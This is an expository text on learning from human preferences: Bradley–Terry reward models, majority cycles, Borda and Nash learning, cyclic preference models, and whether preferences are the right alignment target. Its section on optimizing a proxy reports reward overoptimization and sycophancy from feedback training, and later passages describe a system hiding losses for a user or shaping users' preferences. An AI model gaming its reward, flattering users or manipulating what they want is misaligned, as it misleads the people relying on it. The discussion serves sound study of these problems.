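Many chatbot developers take the second approach, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with a high reward. The reward serves as a proxy utility for the group, and a group may have no utility function even if each of its members has one.

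If three people each rank the manager's drafts by a different one of her three criteria, majority voting reproduces her cycle, with two of the three preferring A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use proportions like these to show why no reward can fit exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two drafts should equal the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. Here the odds are 2 to 1 for every pair, so each difference should be ln 2. The three logarithms add up to about 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three drafts the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

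Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Checking for cycles of three is enough. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

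Cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, at least when people's rankings are random. Three people can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or one in 18. If they rank 300 responses, these can be divided into 100 groups of three, each with an independent one-in-18 chance of a cycle. The probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of people that is three or more, the probability of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially with the number of responses. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, provided the weights measuring popularity stay within fixed limits.

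This objection to reward models is weaker than it may seem. The limits on popularity mean that no response is hopeless, whereas people agree that many real responses are bad. The theorem gives the chance of at least one cycle, not the share of comparisons that a reward model gets wrong. With three responses, a cycle arises in about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings. A cycle among poor responses also does little harm if some other response beats them all. In the same random model, however, such an overall winner is unlikely. With three people, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

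Even when the majorities are consistent, standard training may not follow them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, standard training amounts to the *Borda rule*, which gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three drafts A ≻ B ≻ C and 40 percent rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4, so B wins. This may be the better choice, since nobody ranks B last and 40 percent rank A last. However, the Borda rule treats a lead of two places as twice a lead of one, which rankings alone can't justify.

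A reward model's performance also depends on how it represents responses. Dong and colleagues divide its error into a part caused by responses it can't tell apart and a part caused by contradictions among the comparisons it can distinguish. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In their tests on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detail doesn't by itself force the total up, because responses that are represented separately can still be given equal rewards. In the cycle of three drafts, the rewards are equal and the total error is the same whether the representation separates all three or confuses A with C. The intermediate minimum probably results from how the rewards were fitted.

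### Learning without a single reward

*Nash learning from human feedback* estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, without reducing this to a difference in rewards. It then trains two models against each other, each to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is Fishburn's unbeaten lottery, so in the cycle of three drafts the model produces each a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the solution mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others by a majority.

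Minorities may still never get the response they prefer. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, both Nash learning and unpenalized reward training produce that response every time. Nash learning can also make a response less likely when it becomes more popular. When the preferences in the cycle had strengths of 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for C over A, the unbeaten lottery gave A a probability of 2/6. If the strength of the preference for A over B rises from 1 to 3, A's probability falls to 2/8.

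Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information for a model to produce each response as often as people rank it first. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half ranks them C ≻ B ≻ A, while a second population is split evenly between B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, yet nobody in the first ranks B first and nobody in the second ranks A first. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares of first choices are possible, and guarantee each group's favorite at least some representation.

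In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) consider Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based training, because it is designed for the worst possible opponent. They propose repeatedly replacing a response with one that people tend to prefer. They prove that this method, Nash learning and reward-based training give nearly the same result when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small. The case for giving up rewards therefore depends on how cyclic real preferences are.

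Representing cycles can also take a lot of computation. A model that has to read two responses together must process every pair, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Newer models avoid this by computing a short list of numbers for each response once, then combining two lists with a skew-symmetric function. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary reward difference to such a function. The paper first tests this hybrid on artificial data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. The hybrid's accuracy rose to about 75 percent once it learned which response was the winner, because it then got the three pairs that included the winner right and guessed on the other three. Its accuracy approached 100 percent as it learned the cycle.

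On RewardBench 2, where a preference model usually has to pick the correct response out of four, the improvement is much smaller:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cyclic only, better of two sizes | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid, better of two sizes | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gain for the larger model is less than one percentage point. Two versions of the larger hybrid did better after Huang and colleagues removed a component, so differences of this size may be noise. Cycles are also unlikely to arise on a benchmark with correct answers. The results were clearer when they used the Gemma-based preference models to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the chatbot won 46.8 percent of its comparisons with the hybrid and a new training schedule, and 40.9 percent with Bradley–Terry and the standard schedule.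 GPT models judged these comparisons, so the win rates don't directly measure what people would prefer.

### Optimizing a proxy too hard

A proxy can rank every familiar output correctly and still fail when a system optimizes it. Suppose a manager's utility for a report of p pages is 10p − p², which peaks at five pages. Her assistant has only seen her compare reports of one to four pages and adopts the proxy û = p.

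| Pages | Proxy | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | −24 |

The proxy is order-equivalent to her utility on the reports she has compared. But order equivalence covers only the outputs a system produces, and optimization changes those outputs. A system that maximizes the number of pages will keep adding pages after the fifth.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes the same pattern in language models. As training moves a model further from its starting point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then declines. In the best-known measurements, from 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges so they could track the "true" reward as well as the proxy. *Position* (2026) reports that training on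 human feedback also frequently makes models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear.

Developers usually limit the damage by penalizing distance from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy produces each response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward. Suppose the original model produces two responses equally often and 51 percent of people prefer the first, which gives a reward difference of 0.04. The trained model then produces the first response 51 percent of the time at τ = 1 and 98 percent of the time at τ = 0.01. A stronger penalty protects minority tastes and guards against errors in the proxy, but it also limits improvement, and developers can't tell from the proxy where the true reward peaks.

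The 2026 experiments optimize their proxies only a little. In ARCANE's tests, each doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by about 0.03, with no decline at eight attempts, but choosing the best of eight is mild optimization. Language models also grade 74 percent of the criteria in the expert rubrics, so an output that exploited their errors would raise the "true" score too. Huang and colleagues trained their chatbots for three rounds and report that some of the baselines collapsed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, training against the purely cyclic model gave a final score of 7.70 out of 10, compared with 8.29 for their full method.

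### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a system that optimized a perfect proxy would only give the manager what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems. They object to four assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents must maximize expected utility, that aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

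Their deepest objection is that people form preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves these out. The manager may prefer A to C because A is honest about last year's losses. A system that has only her ranking can't predict whether she would accept a new draft that is accurate but misleading. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. If she wants the losses hidden from the board, a system that maximizes her utility will help her hide them.

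Preferences also change, and a system can help to change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy expressed preferences by respecting people or by shaping what they want so that they comply, and that measuring satisfaction can't tell the two apart. ARCANE's utility gap has this weakness. If the coordinator's questions persuade the manager that she cares about formatting, U* moves towards the rubric and the gap shrinks, even though the draft is no better.

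Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate these standards. They don't claim to have a decisive argument. They accept that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

Even with standards, an assistant still has to compare options. A good assistant should be candid and discreet, and when a report can't be both, the assistant has to choose. If its choices are consistent, some utility function fits them. People who negotiate standards also have preferences about them, and three groups choosing among three standards can form the same majority cycle as three people choosing among drafts. Preferences also have the advantage of leaving the decision with the person whose report it is, and anyone who wants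 to overrule her by appealing to a standard needs to explain why.

This reply shows that standards raise the same problems of estimation and aggregation, but it doesn't show that preferences are the right thing to estimate. Asking people what a good assistant should do is different from asking what they want from their own. The manager might agree that an assistant shouldn't hide losses but still wish hers would. Her preferences are a sensible target when the system is choosing between a curt draft and a friendly one, but a worse target when other people rely on the report or when the system can influence what she wants.

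The experiments in ARCANE arguably fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal better than they fit ARCANE's own formalism. When two experts wrote rubrics for the same 20 tasks, the rubric weights differed by only 3.2 points on average. Such rubrics probably describe what a profession considers good work rather than any one client's hidden utility.
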